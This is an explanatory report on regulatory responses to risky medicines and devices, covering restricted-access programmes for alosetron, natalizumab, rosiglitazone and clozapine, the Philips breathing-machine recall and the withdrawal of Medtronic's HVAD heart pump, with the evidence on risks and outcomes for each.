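About 275,000 people took alosetron in its first nine months on the market, and the new rules left an estimated 100,000 eligible, according to California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market*. Only 29,072 patients received it from November 2002 to June 2008, about a tenth as many as in those first nine months, over a period seven times as long.

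That count comes from *Ischemic colitis and complications of constipation associated with the use of alosetron* (2010), a study of side effects reported under the programme. Per 1,000 patient-years, there were 0.95 cases of ischaemic colitis and 0.36 of serious constipation. Both rates were similar to those before the withdrawal, as predicted in the FDA memo, but the cases were much milder. None involved surgery, a transfusion or death, and all the patients improved after promptly stopping the drug.

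If each prescription lasted a month, these rates amount to only about 22 cases. Before the drug's return, nearly a quarter of reported cases had led to surgery, so 22 cases would have meant about five operations. Chance is unlikely to explain why there were none, although the two sets of reports are not strictly comparable. Warning patients to stop at the first symptoms could plausibly explain the difference, but so could the FDA's halving of the recommended dose, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

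Longer follow-up suggests that the programme worked better against serious constipation than against ischaemic colitis. Tong, Nicandro and colleagues (2013), in *A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety*, counted 29 cases of ischaemic colitis and 7 of serious constipation by the end of 2011. The rate of constipation cases declined over time, while the rate of ischaemic colitis stayed at about 1 per 1,000 patient-years. Patients can notice constipation and stop the tablets before it becomes dangerous, whereas ischaemic colitis gives less warning. Both studies depend on doctors' reports, so the true rates may be higher.

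It is harder to say what happened to the women who did not get alosetron, and nobody counted how many wanted it but could not find a doctor to prescribe it. Some of the fall in use was intended, because many earlier users had milder IBS. But most of the estimated 100,000 eligible women did not get the drug either. In a review, Lewis suggests that doctors worried about safety and the programme's legal implications; the drug's later owner paid for the review's writing support. Cost may also have limited use, since the company had said the programme would raise the price above the earlier $175 a month.

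### How natalizumab's single risk became several

The ban on combining natalizumab with other MS drugs was based on a reasonable guess, because both of the first MS patients with PML had also been taking interferon. The guess proved inadequate, since the first two new cases after the drug's return occurred in 2008, in European patients taking natalizumab alone.

As cases accumulated, the FDA could look for what the patients had in common. Case reports show how many people fell ill after three years on a drug, but calculating the risk also requires the number who took it that long and stayed well, which a register records. Jones and Katz credit "complete" follow-up with identifying two risk factors, treatment for more than two years and earlier use of immunosuppressants (drugs that weaken the immune system). The FDA added both to the drug's label by April 2011.

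The third risk factor was having antibodies to the JC virus, which show that a person has been exposed to it. The FDA cleared a blood test for these antibodies in January 2012. By then there had been 201 cases of PML among about 96,600 patients worldwide, or 2.1 per 1,000, according to the FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012).

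The agency assumed that 55 percent of patients with MS on the drug had the antibodies. If practically all PML occurs in that group, its average risk is 2.1 ÷ 0.55, or about 3.8 per 1,000, and the risk for the other 45 percent is close to zero. The other two factors divide the antibody-positive group further. The FDA's estimates, in cases per 1,000 antibody-positive patients, were:

| Time on natalizumab | No earlier immunosuppressant | Earlier immunosuppressant |
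|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 months | under 1 | 2 |
| 25 to 48 months | 4 | 11 |

Doctors later began using the level of antibodies as well as their presence. Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025) review the resulting risk estimates in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*. A patient with a negative test has a risk of about 1 in 10,000. For a patient with an antibody index above 1.5 who has been treated for two to four years, the risk is 1 in 113, almost 90 times as high. Doctors can now give these two patients very different advice, whereas in 2006 both would have been told their risk was 1 in 1,000.

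In one study that Glenn and colleagues cite, about 11 percent of patients who initially tested negative became positive during treatment, so doctors repeat the test roughly every six months. Patients whose index rises above 1.5 can switch to another drug. Those who stay on natalizumab despite a positive test can have brain scans every three to four months, which may detect PML before symptoms appear. Patients tend to do better when PML is found that early.

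There is also some evidence that high-risk patients act on the results. In a Japanese study, *Long-term effects of natalizumab on MRI activity and clinical outcomes*, 45 patients stopped treatment because of concern about PML, and 40 of them had at some point recorded an index above 0.9. Thirteen years after natalizumab's return, the TOUCH register was still providing evidence on how to use the drug more safely. A 2019 analysis of the register, described in the same paper, found a lower risk of PML in patients who had their infusions further apart.

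It is less clear whether the programme prevented many cases. The FDA officials ended their slides with the question "Does it really help?" Worldwide, cases rose from 42 in March 2010 to 566 in June 2015, according to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*. Much of this increase is due to more people taking the drug for longer. About 7,000 people had received it before the withdrawal, so unlike alosetron, it was used far more widely after its return than before.

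The overall rate is a better measure of progress, but it has fallen slowly. *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus* reports only a modest fall nearly four years after antibody testing began. The rate responds slowly because it divides all cases since the launch by all patients treated since the launch. It fell from 3.96 per 1,000 patients in mid-2015 to 3.43 in February 2024, so fewer cases must have been added per new patient after mid-2015 than before. Some of that difference may be due to the test, and some to newer patients having had less time to fall ill.

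Many patients at high risk also kept taking natalizumab, even though their risk could be measured. They had few good alternatives in 2006 but have several now. Glenn and colleagues note that ocrelizumab, a newer MS drug, has similar benefits and a risk of PML that is orders of magnitude lower. For someone with a high antibody index, the case for natalizumab is therefore much weaker than it was when the FDA let it return.

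### Rosiglitazone and uncertain evidence

Nobody seriously doubted that alosetron and natalizumab caused some of the harm, but regulators were less sure about rosiglitazone, a type 2 diabetes drug sold as Avandia. A 2007 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many trials, suggested that it raised the risk of heart attack. In 2010 European regulators suspended the drug, while the FDA kept it available through a restricted-access programme. US patients and prescribers had to enrol, and ordinary pharmacies could no longer supply it. Use dropped to a few thousand patients, according to AJMC's *FDA Lifts Avandia Restrictions but Most Find Action Moot*.

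Researchers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute later rechecked the outcomes of RECORD, the manufacturer's large trial comparing rosiglitazone with standard diabetes drugs. They confirmed its original finding of no increase in heart attacks or deaths. In November 2013 the FDA concluded that these data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007 (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2014). The agency dropped the enrolment requirement and let retail pharmacies stock the drug again. It ended the last special requirements two years later (FDA, 2015).

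This does not make the 2010 decision unreasonable. Other diabetes drugs were available, so a false alarm would do most patients little harm, whereas a missed increase in heart attacks could have killed many people. The reassurance was also limited, since the Duke review pointed out problems in RECORD's design. But experts who spoke to AJMC thought that lifting the restrictions made little difference by then, because doctors had moved on to other drugs.

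Restricted access had an advantage over the European suspension because it let a few thousand Americans keep taking rosiglitazone, whose main alleged danger later looked doubtful. But it did not settle whether the drug was safe, and the new evidence came from rechecking an existing trial. Natalizumab's register could show who was at risk because PML is very rare in people with MS who are not taking such drugs. Heart attacks are common in people with diabetes, so a register of rosiglitazone users alone could not have shown whether the drug was causing extra ones.

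### When the restriction does harm

Restricted access can also deny treatment to people who need it, and the best example is clozapine, which treats schizophrenia. It often works when other drugs have failed, and it reduces the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics, according to The Medical Letter (2025). It can also cause severe neutropenia, a potentially fatal shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. US pharmacies could dispense it only to enrolled patients whose prescribers had reported a recent blood count. The FDA calls this kind of programme a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS.

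A late blood test or a missing form could therefore leave a severely ill person without the drug. Patients and carers described such problems at an advisory meeting in November 2024, where the panel voted 14 to 1 against keeping the programme's requirements. In February 2025, the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part. This followed a long advocacy effort, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025). The FDA formally removed the programme on 13 June.

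The agency based its decision on a review of published research, its database of side-effect reports, and studies with Brigham and Women's Hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its own Sentinel monitoring system. The studies together covered 20 years of data. The FDA (2025) concluded that the risk of neutropenia is greatest in the first months of treatment, particularly the first 18 weeks, but never reaches zero. It also found that prescribers understand the danger better than they did when the agency approved clozapine in 1989. It still recommends the same blood tests, but pharmacists no longer have to see the results.

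The panel's lone dissenter, the psychiatrist Walter Dunn, accepted that clozapine saves lives but argued that a programme could still be useful in the first 18 weeks to guide monitoring and help patients, prescribers and pharmacies communicate (Healio, 2024). The American Society of Clinical Psychopharmacology pointed out that pharmacies can now dispense clozapine without knowing the patient's blood count. If a doctor forgets a test, the pharmacist may no longer catch the mistake.

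The FDA's evidence does not fully answer this concern. The data came mostly from years when blood tests were compulsory, so they cannot show how often doctors will skip tests that are no longer required. The agency's announcement also gave no estimate of how many people the programme kept off clozapine, so the benefit of ending it is uncertain too. The panel's near-unanimity carries some weight, because its members agreed that testing should continue and objected only to making supply depend on the paperwork.

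Whether a missed check should block supply depends on how the delay would affect the patient. Natalizumab's effects can last up to 12 weeks after an infusion, so a few days' delay over a checklist probably does little harm. The same rule is much more dangerous for clozapine patients, who take the drug every day and may soon become psychotic or suicidal if they run out.

Regulators can also loosen a programme gradually. The FDA made alosetron's prescriber training voluntary and abolished the sticker in 2016, then monitored side effects. It found no sign that they had become more frequent or severe, according to FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*, and ended the programme in 2023. With clozapine, the FDA dropped enrolment and compulsory reporting for everyone at once. Keeping the compulsory test for the first 18 weeks would have preserved the check when the risk was highest,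 without putting long-term patients at risk of losing their medicine over a missing result.

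## Philips breathing machines: a recall with too few replacements

In June 2021 Philips, a Dutch health technology company, recalled millions of breathing machines made by its subsidiary Philips Respironics, but had far too few replacements for the people who used them every night. The FDA could abolish the paperwork that had kept clozapine patients from getting their drug, but a shortage takes longer to fix.

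### What was wrong with the machines

Most of the machines treated obstructive sleep apnoea. A CPAP (continuous positive airway pressure) machine blows air through a mask to hold the sleeper's airway open. A bilevel machine does the same, but with a higher pressure for breathing in than for breathing out. The recall also covered ventilators, which some patients need to stay alive.

Philips had fitted the machines with polyurethane foam to reduce noise and vibration. The foam could crumble into black particles that users might inhale or swallow, and it could give off harmful chemicals. The breakdown was worse in heat and humidity, or when owners used ozone cleaners, which Philips had not approved.

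The evidence of harm was thin at that point. In its recall announcement, Philips reported a complaint rate of 0.03 percent for 2020 and said it knew of no deaths. Belkora and colleagues count about 1,300 complaints, with 11 patients needing treatment for symptoms such as headache, cough or sinus infection, and none admitted to hospital. Philips still listed cancer among the possible effects. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, the company had limited data and assumed a "reasonable worst-case scenario".

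The complaint rate may have been misleadingly low. According to guidance from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, Philips acknowledged that users might not notice or report the particles. ProPublica and other news organisations later found that Philips had not told the FDA about thousands more complaints it received before the recall. The Journal reported in March 2026 that the company "comprehensively rejects" allegations in some US media about the recall.

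A worst-case estimate of a machine's risks is a sensible basis for halting sales, but it leaves out the harm that people who already depend on the machine could suffer without it.

Estimates of the number of recalled machines vary widely. The trade magazine HomeCare reported 3 to 4 million at the time of the recall, Belkora and colleagues give about 5 million, and the FDA now gives 15 million worldwide. The lower figures most likely cover only machines still in use, while the highest covers every machine sold. The recall applied to all units of the listed models made before 26 April 2021, some of them distributed as early as 2009, but Philips advised replacing a machine after five years. Many of the 15 million must therefore have been stored away or discarded by 2021. This makes the lower figures a better guide to how many replacements people needed, and the highest a better guide to how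 many people may have been exposed to the foam.

### Advice to stop, then advice to ask a doctor

On 14 June 2021, Philips told American users of CPAP and bilevel machines to "discontinue use of your device" and work with their doctor or equipment supplier on other treatment. If they had no alternative, they were to ask a doctor whether the benefits of continuing outweighed the risks. But Philips told ventilator users not to stop using their machines until they had spoken to a doctor.

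Sleep specialists objected to the advice for apnoea patients. Untreated apnoea causes daytime sleepiness and raises the risk of road accidents, heart problems and stroke. A 2025 meta-analysis of more than a million patients linked CPAP to a lower risk of death, according to Lab Online's *Sleep apnoea patients who use CPAP live longer* (2025). However, Medtrade reported that the result was announced by ResMed, a rival manufacturer, and people who use their machines consistently may be healthier in other ways, which could partly explain the link. Stopping treatment also carries a more immediate risk, because drivers may soon become sleepy at the wheel.

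The FDA never adopted Philips' default advice to stop using the machines. Its first safety communication, on 30 June, urged patients to ask their health care provider what to do. Philips did not change its advice to match until 16 November, so for almost five months American patients could read different instructions from the manufacturer and the regulator. Hospitals had to reconcile the two. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Philips Recall Notice*, for example, passed on the advice to stop but added that people with severe apnoea might choose to continue.

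AASM recommended prescribing an unaffected machine where possible. Otherwise, it advised the doctor and patient to consider the severity of the patient's symptoms, any other illnesses, and whether the patient did a job in which sleepiness could endanger people. The FDA eventually wrote in its *Recommendations for Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* that, for some patients, stopping may be riskier than continuing.

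Australia told patients from the start to see a doctor before changing their treatment. The Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Urgent Product Defect Correction* (2021), dated 1 July, warned that stopping suddenly "could have an immediate and detrimental effect on patient health". Philips (2021) repeated the warning in its Australian notice the next day, while still telling Americans with the same machines to stop using them.

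The US and Australia both told patients to see a doctor, so in practice their advice differed only on what to do before the appointment. A patient who followed the instructions but could not get an appointment would have stopped treatment in the US and continued it in Australia. Many patients were in that position. *Philips Respironics recall puts patients in a bind*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, quotes a researcher who pointed out that hundreds of thousands of users could not all see their doctors at once.

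### Who got a replacement first

Philips asked owners to register their machines online or by phone and planned to replace them in order of registration. In September 2021, it expected to finish in about 12 months. That month the FDA put CPAP and bilevel machines on its list of devices in shortage, where they stayed until July 2023. The shortage also affected new patients. In December 2021, Philips could not fill Australian orders for their CPAP and bilevel machines, according to the TGA.

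First come, first served favored people who heard the news early and knew how to register, though it was simple and looked impartial. Many people had not heard about the recall. In March 2022, nine months after it began, the FDA judged Philips' efforts to notify people inadequate and ordered the company to tell all users, suppliers and health care providers. The agency also passed on clinicians' and patients' concerns that the queue might neglect people for whom going without treatment was especially dangerous. Philips' online portal then let patients submit extra information to seek priority. Those who did not provide it kept their place by date of registration.

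Some patients avoided the wait by buying a new machine themselves. A doctor writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that a surprising number had paid $500 or more, while many others were still waiting after a year. Others had registered but could not get a replacement because they no longer had an equipment supplier to confirm their prescription.

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the health service for US veterans, tried to allocate machines by clinical need, but first it had to find the users. Its equipment database listed 502,358 veterans who had received Philips machines, and records of supplies for the machines brought the total to 725,145. Staff emailed all of them and posted letters to the 201,884 they could not reach by email. After three attempts, 51 percent had opened the emails, compared with the usual 15 percent.

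VHA's ethics centre considered three methods: first come, first served, a lottery, and clinical need. It recommended clinical need, giving priority to patients who would benefit most from treatment and making those wait whom a delay would harm least. Sleep specialists turned this into three tiers:

| Tier | Who was in it | Options while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Veterans with other illnesses and symptoms that might come from the machine, a machine more than five years old, visible particles, or a history of ozone or ultraviolet cleaning | An unaffected machine from VHA for the most urgent cases, if available; otherwise continue with the old one |
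| 2 | Moderate to severe apnoea and other illnesses, but no such symptoms | Continue, or stop and try another treatment |
| 3 | Mild apnoea, no other illnesses and no such symptoms | Stop and try another treatment where suitable |

The tiers combine the danger from the machine with the danger of going without treatment. Most of the Tier 1 criteria concern the machine, while Tiers 2 and 3 differ mainly in how ill the patient would be without treatment. A veteran with severe apnoea and a clean, fairly new machine could therefore wait behind one with mild apnoea and a six-year-old machine. That ranking is reasonable if the first veteran can safely keep using their current machine while they wait, which depends on the foam in newer machines being in good condition.

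VHA invited people to appointments to assign them to tiers, although using their medical records would have been faster. It did so because records rarely showed whether someone had used an ozone cleaner or seen black particles, or how they weighed the risk of the old machine against the benefit of treatment. Clinicians used a shared template to ask about these things, discuss the risks and record a joint decision.

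The drawback of the appointments was the workload. If every veteran had booked one, the 793 sleep providers VHA invited to its training sessions would have had about 900 extra appointments each. Appointments also favoured veterans who answered the invitation, a weakness they shared with Philips' queue. VHA could at least have used records to help decide whom to call first.

The case study by Belkora and colleagues shows that a large health system can find the users of a recalled machine, agree on a ranking and give clinicians a common way to apply it. The researchers did not evaluate outcomes or compare VHA's approach with another, so the study cannot show that the ranking prevented any harm. Several of them had also helped run the response. VHA's ranking applied only to the machines it could supply itself. Other veterans still depended on Philips' timetable, which the template described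 to them as beyond VHA's control.

Like VHA, the Cleveland Clinic tailored its advice. It contacted 15,759 patients and gave its clinicians a similar decision guide. The patients whom clinicians advised to continue had more severe apnoea and more heart and lung disease, as one would expect if clinicians were weighing the danger of stopping.

### What users did

A CPAP machine, unlike an implanted device, is easy to stop using without telling anyone. But many machines record their hours of use, so researchers could check whether people kept using them after the warning.

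The best evidence comes from a study at Austin Health, a Melbourne hospital service, published in the *Internal Medicine Journal* and described in *Philips recall cut CPAP use despite TGA advice* (O'Rourke, 2026). Researchers compared nightly use before the Australian notice with use in the six months after it. Among 368 patients with usable data, average use fell by almost a quarter, from 5.56 to 4.23 hours, a drop of 1.33 hours (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.55). Use fell in 76.1 percent of patients and rose in 23 percent. About 6 percent of those who cut back, or roughly 17 people, stopped altogether.

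These patients were in a subsidised programme for people on low incomes, and none could afford to buy or hire another machine, so they were not switching to a rival product. Their apnoea was severe on average, with about 48 interruptions to breathing per hour of sleep. Even after the fall, average use remained above four hours a night, the usual threshold for adequate treatment, but the benefit tends to grow with each extra hour.

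The study probably overstates the effect of the recall somewhat. The programme used only Philips machines, so there was no comparison group, and use might have fallen anyway because of the pandemic or because people tire of wearing a mask. The figure of 76.1 percent also includes people who cut back only slightly. Still, without a general change, about as many people should have increased their use as reduced it, but more than three times as many reduced it as increased it.

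The patients who cut back tended to be older and to have milder apnoea, while those who increased their use had more severe disease. Doctors would have recommended the same pattern, which suggests that some patients judged their own risk fairly well. But the average patient had severe apnoea and still lost more than an hour of treatment a night. In follow-up calls, many said they were anxious about the machines and would have preferred to decide with a clinician. The researchers blamed alarmist media coverage and delays in getting medical care.

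American evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Robbins, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 136 sleep clinicians between June and November 2022 for *Quantifying the impact of the Philips recall on patients with sleep apnea*. Of these clinicians, 62.4 percent had advised patients to continue with a recalled machine and 9.3 percent had encouraged them to stop. The clinicians reported that 59.9 percent of patients continued and 26.5 percent stopped. More than a third were still waiting for a replacement.

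The share of Americans who stopped was several times higher than at Austin Health, where it was under 5 percent. Philips' advice to stop may explain part of the gap. But the American figure comes from clinicians' estimates, which may be far off, while the Australian one comes from patients' recorded use. Some Americans could also turn to another treatment.

Clinicians may have reached patients too late. Robbins and colleagues found that patients most often first heard about the recall from the news. One equipment supplier told HomeCare that customers were calling their device a "cancer machine". Even well-founded advice to keep using the device may not reassure someone who already believes it causes cancer. Neither study measured accidents, strokes or deaths, so the harm from this lost treatment remains unknown.

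### Later evidence on the foam

The evidence on cancer, the most frightening of the possible effects, is now fairly reassuring. The largest study, *Association between a recalled positive airway pressure device and incident cancer* (Kendzerska, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2024), followed 231,692 people in Ontario who had started treatment between 2012 and 2018. About a quarter had one of the recalled machines. Over a median of 6.3 years, users of the recalled machines had 78.8 cancers per 10,000 person-years, compared with 74.0 among users of other brands.

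After the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, the gap disappeared. The hazard ratio, which is 1 when the risks are equal, was 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.06. An increase of more than about 6 percent is therefore unlikely. At the rate for other brands, a 6 percent increase would mean about 4 extra cancers per 10,000 person-years. Two smaller studies, with 1,220 and 1,648 users of Philips machines, also found no excess.

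None of this rules out a cancer that takes decades to develop. The comparison was also between brands, not between people who had and had not inhaled degraded foam. If only a few machines shed enough foam to cause harm, the average for the brand might not show the danger to their users.

The evidence about the lungs is less reassuring. In 2022, a Swedish study concluded that the foam might contribute to airway symptoms and obstructive lung disease. Philips (2022) objected that the study had not accounted for differences such as smoking and lacked information on which machine each patient used. These are serious weaknesses, but they leave the question open. Valdes Bracamontes and Dubey (2025), in *There Was Something in the Air*, describe a patient whose newly diagnosed interstitial lung disease, a disorder of the tissue around the air sacs, cleared up after the patient stopped using a recalled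 machine. One case cannot establish a cause, but the recovery makes the connection more plausible.

Reports of injury rose sharply after the recall. Philips had filed 30 reports about the foam with the FDA between 2011 and April 2021, none involving injury or death. By the end of September 2023, the agency had received more than 116,000, including 561 reports of deaths, according to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*. The reported problems included cancer, pneumonia and asthma, among many other conditions.

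Anyone can submit a report, and nobody has to verify that the machine was responsible, so the 561 deaths don't show how many people the foam killed. Among millions of mostly middle-aged or older users, many would have died in those years anyway. Publicity surely accounts for much of the increase. The low number beforehand is not good evidence of safety either, given the complaints that journalists say Philips never passed on.

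Philips now says it does not expect the sleep machines to cause appreciable harm, though some tests continue. The FDA has not endorsed that conclusion. In October 2023, Shuren (2023), the head of its device centre, wrote in *CDRH Provides Update on Philips June 2021 Recall* that the company's testing was inadequate to evaluate the risks fully, and Philips agreed to do more. For most people with moderate or severe apnoea, continuing to use the machine until a replacement arrived now looks like the better choice, at least if it was in good condition. Neither they nor their doctors could have been confident of that in June 2021.

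### Settlements and the end of the programme

Some repaired CPAP and bilevel machines had wrong or duplicate serial numbers, which could make them deliver the wrong pressure or no treatment at all. In some repaired ventilators, the new foam could come loose and block the air inlet. Until April 2023, Philips also reported 2.46 million replacement machines and repair kits on its website, including kits it had sent to its own repair centres. The FDA warned that far fewer had reached American patients, who might misjudge how long they would wait if they relied on that figure.

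The recall moved faster in Australia, where Philips had corrected about 20 percent of registered machines by December 2021 and more than 60 percent by July 2022. The TGA had fined the company for delays in providing information and required weekly progress meetings.

In May 2022, the FDA proposed ordering Philips to submit a plan for repairs, replacements or refunds. The agency's device centre had not used this power in the previous decade. Patients did not get an enforceable plan until April 2024, through a consent decree, which is a court order agreed by both sides. The decree also restricted production and sales of new machines at several Philips sites until the company met certain requirements.

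The recall is still having legal consequences. On 10 October 2026, a Dutch court rejected shareholders' demand for an inquiry into how Philips had handled and disclosed the problem (Reuters, *Philips wins Dutch court battle with shareholders over recall*, 2026). On 3 November, Philips announced an agreement in principle to settle with the US Justice Department for €288 million (Darroch, *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m*, 2026).

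The replacement programme for sleep machines is almost over. Philips stopped accepting registrations in the US and Canada on 31 December 2024 and closed its US patient portal on 1 January 2026. Philips reports in its *Voluntary Recall Information* that it has dealt with 99 percent of "actionable" registrations for sleep machines worldwide. That figure excludes incomplete registrations and people who never registered. Work on the ventilators continues. North Americans who missed the deadline can still return a recalled machine free of charge, and Australians can still register theirs.

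## The HVAD heart pump: no new implants, continued support for existing patients

The device company Medtronic stopped selling the HVAD heart pump on 3 June 2021, ending new implants. A better pump was available, whereas many Philips users kept their old machines because replacements were scarce. But switching pumps meant another heart operation, so Medtronic left about 4,000 people worldwide with the ones they already had.

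### What the pump did

The HVAD is a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), a pump that surgeons attach to the main pumping chamber of a failing heart. A spinning impeller pushes blood from the chamber into the circulation. A cable runs through the skin to a controller and batteries, which the patient carries everywhere. Some patients need an LVAD until they receive a donor heart, and others need one for life.

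When an HVAD stops, the usual cause is that someone has disconnected both power sources at once, according to *Global best practices consensus* (Hayward, Adachi and colleagues, 2022), a guide by specialists from several countries. Patients whose own hearts still have some strength may reach a hospital in time, but those who depend entirely on the pump may die immediately. Blood can also clot in the stopped pump, and restarting the pump may send the clot into the circulation.

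Some HVADs did not restart when power returned after an interruption. Medtronic's *Pump delay or failure to restart* explains that slight changes in the shape of the impeller or its housing can make the two rub together, and the friction can prevent a restart. This fault does not stop a running pump, but patients need a new controller about every two years, and changing it interrupts the pump, so a routine replacement could cause an emergency in a patient whose pump has the fault.

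### The evidence against it

By April 2021, Medtronic had received 106 complaints of pumps that restarted late or not at all, according to its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021). Fourteen patients died and 13 had their pumps removed. The company had explained the failures in three production lots but not in other pumps, about 0.4 percent of which were affected.

Strokes were a more common danger. Medtronic (2021) cited a growing number of studies in which HVAD patients had more strokes and deaths than patients with other pumps. The main rival was Abbott's HeartMate 3, available in the US since 2017. On the day of the withdrawal, Medtronic's chief executive, Geoff Martha, said that "the Abbott device is better for patients", according to the Star Tribune's *How Medtronic's billion-dollar HeartWare device went bust* (2022).

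A study published eight weeks later gave a clearer idea of the difference. Johns Hopkins Medicine, whose researchers led the study, says it compared 6,205 patients in Intermacs, a North American registry of heart pumps. MedTech Dive (2021) reported that 16.4 percent of HVAD patients and 6.4 percent of HeartMate 3 patients had a stroke or a temporary interruption of blood flow to the brain. Part of the gap arose because HVAD patients were followed for longer, a median of 12 months compared with 9 for HeartMate 3 patients. After a rough adjustment for the extra time, the HVAD rate was still about twice as high.

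Some British doctors had evidence of the problem much earlier. Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge stopped using the HVAD in February 2018, according to the BBC's *Hospitals knew a heart device led to more patients' deaths*. An NHS audit in April 2019 found that 54 of 119 HVAD patients had died within two years, compared with 15 of 97 HeartMate 3 patients. Two other centres, which doubted the audit's reliability, kept implanting the HVAD until 2021. The NHS did not share the data with the MHRA.

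Of the 80 British patients who received an HVAD between October 2018 and June 2021, 39 died within three years. If their death rate had matched the 19 percent among HeartMate 3 patients, about 15 would have died. Doctors did not assign the pumps at random, so the HVAD may not have caused the whole difference. The delay also left more people living with a pump that was later withdrawn.

### The two rules

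Medtronic told doctors to stop implanting the HVAD at once and not to remove working pumps as a precaution. The FDA supported both instructions. Its *Stop New Implants of the Medtronic HVAD System* (2021) advised that the risks of removal would generally outweigh the benefits, but that doctors and patients should decide individual cases. In August the FDA classified Medtronic's action as a Class I recall.

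Abbott said it could meet the extra demand for its competing pump, so new patients needed no long transition period. Medtronic offered to arrange training on Abbott's pump for hospitals that had implanted only the HVAD. It also let doctors implant an HVAD from the hospital's stock when a patient urgently needed a pump and they could not obtain another, provided doctor and patient first completed a form acknowledging the risks. Medtronic planned to collect the remaining stock, so this exception could not last long.

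The HVAD policy was a form of grandfathering, as with PCB transformers, except that the equipment was implanted in patients. It avoided two problems that co-proxamol had raised. An HVAD endangers only the person who has it, and the number of users could not keep growing once hospitals had no pumps left to implant.

### Why patients kept a worse pump

A surgeon replacing an HVAD with a HeartMate 3 has to deal with mismatches between the pumps in a patient whose heart is already failing. Hayward and colleagues note that the two pumps need different-sized holes in the heart and different-sized attachment rings, and that the tubes carrying blood away also differ.

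Cogswell, Cantor and colleagues (2021), in *HVAD to Heartmate 3 Device Exchange*, found only 45 exchanges of an HVAD for a HeartMate 3 in the Intermacs registry from December 2017 to March 2021. They estimated that 73.8 percent of patients survived for six months after the exchange, compared with 79.0 percent of those who stayed on the HVAD. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to support exchanging pumps electively.

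That conclusion is sound, but the study is weaker evidence that exchange is harmful. Among 45 patients, a gap of 5.2 percentage points amounts to about two deaths. The study used 70% confidence intervals, and the more usual 95% interval would be nearly twice as wide and probably include 79%. Surgeons also seldom replace a pump that is working well, so many of these patients were probably having problems before the operation.

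For patients who had to have a new pump, the HeartMate 3 looked clearly better. One-year survival was 85.9 percent after an exchange to the HeartMate 3 and 66.6 percent after an exchange to another HVAD, which 234 patients had received. (Survival cannot rise from 73.8 percent at six months to 85.9 percent at a year. The two figures come from separate analyses and do not belong on the same curve.)

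The best argument for replacing the pumps comes from longer follow-up. *Five-Year Outcome After Continuous Flow LVAD With Full-Magnetic (HeartMate 3) Versus Hybrid* (Francica, Loforte and colleagues, 2023) matched 130 Italian HVAD patients with 130 similar HeartMate 3 patients. Five-year survival was 41.7 percent with the HVAD and 64.1 percent with the HeartMate 3. About 30 percent of HVAD patients had a bleeding stroke within five years, compared with fewer than 10 percent of HeartMate 3 patients. The study was not randomised, and the HVAD patients tended to have earlier operations, so better care in later years may explain some of the difference.

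Even if the pump explains all of it, the Italian study is relevant to choosing a pump for new patients, who need an operation either way. But existing patients can avoid surgery by keeping the HVAD. To benefit from an exchange, they must survive the operation and then live long enough for the better pump to make up for the risk of surgery.

Some rough arithmetic shows how long that might take. Spread evenly over five years, the Italian figures mean that about 16 percent of surviving HVAD patients die each year, compared with 8.5 percent of HeartMate 3 patients. Suppose the exchange operation kills 20 percent of patients and the survivors then do as well as other HeartMate 3 patients:

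| Years from the decision | Alive if they keep the HVAD | Alive if they exchange it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 2 | 70% | 67% |
| 3 | 59% | 61% |
| 5 | 42% | 51% |

On these assumptions, more patients would be alive without an exchange for about two and a half years, and fewer after that. If the operation killed 10 percent of patients, the advantage of not operating would last about 15 months. If it killed 40 percent, the advantage would last at least five years. The true risk for a stable patient is uncertain. *Evolution of thrombolytic therapy in patients with HeartWare ventricular assist device thrombosis* reports that at one centre only 72.2 percent of 18 patients, many of them emergencies, were alive three months after surgery to exchange an HVAD.

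The calculation suggests that exchanging the pump makes little sense for someone likely to receive a donor heart soon. In the Italian study, five-year survival among patients awaiting a transplant was similar with either pump. Among those who were to keep the pump for life, five-year survival was 37 percent with the HVAD and 59.9 percent with the HeartMate 3. These patients have the most to gain from an exchange, but they were also older, about 67 on average, which probably makes another operation more dangerous. A general rule against removal, with exceptions for individual patients, was therefore reasonable, though a few patients may have lost years of life by keeping the HVAD.

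### Keeping a withdrawn pump running

Medtronic promised to keep supplying batteries and controllers, without which the rule against removal would have been useless. The company's support programme, described in its *Left Ventricular Assist Device (LVAD) for Advanced Heart Failure*, also includes a central team of engineers and at least one HVAD-trained specialist in each region of the world. They help clinics train patients, maintain equipment and interpret the pump's data.

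Clinics needed this help because their staff were losing experience with the HVAD, and Hayward and colleagues wrote their guide for that reason six months after the withdrawal. The HVAD displays a waveform of blood flow that can reveal a clot or an abnormal heart rhythm. The HeartMate 3 has no such display, so staff who now implant only that pump do not learn to read the waveform in their ordinary work.

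Better care could also make the old pump safer. In one trial, HVAD patients whose doctors controlled their blood pressure intensively had 24.2 percent fewer strokes than patients in an earlier trial, and about half as many bleeding strokes. The guide also recommends changing controllers in hospital where possible, with surgical help available in case the pump does not restart.

That precaution cost patients money, and some of them spoke to reporters for ProPublica's *Get this thing out of my chest* in late 2021. Dennis Partner, who lived on disability insurance in Indiana, had to go to hospital for a five-minute controller change that he could previously have done at home. His share of the bill was $2,556. Medtronic had expanded its warranty to help with such costs, but the patients interviewed had not heard about the expansion. The company said four patients had contacted it since June and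 that it had covered costs for two.

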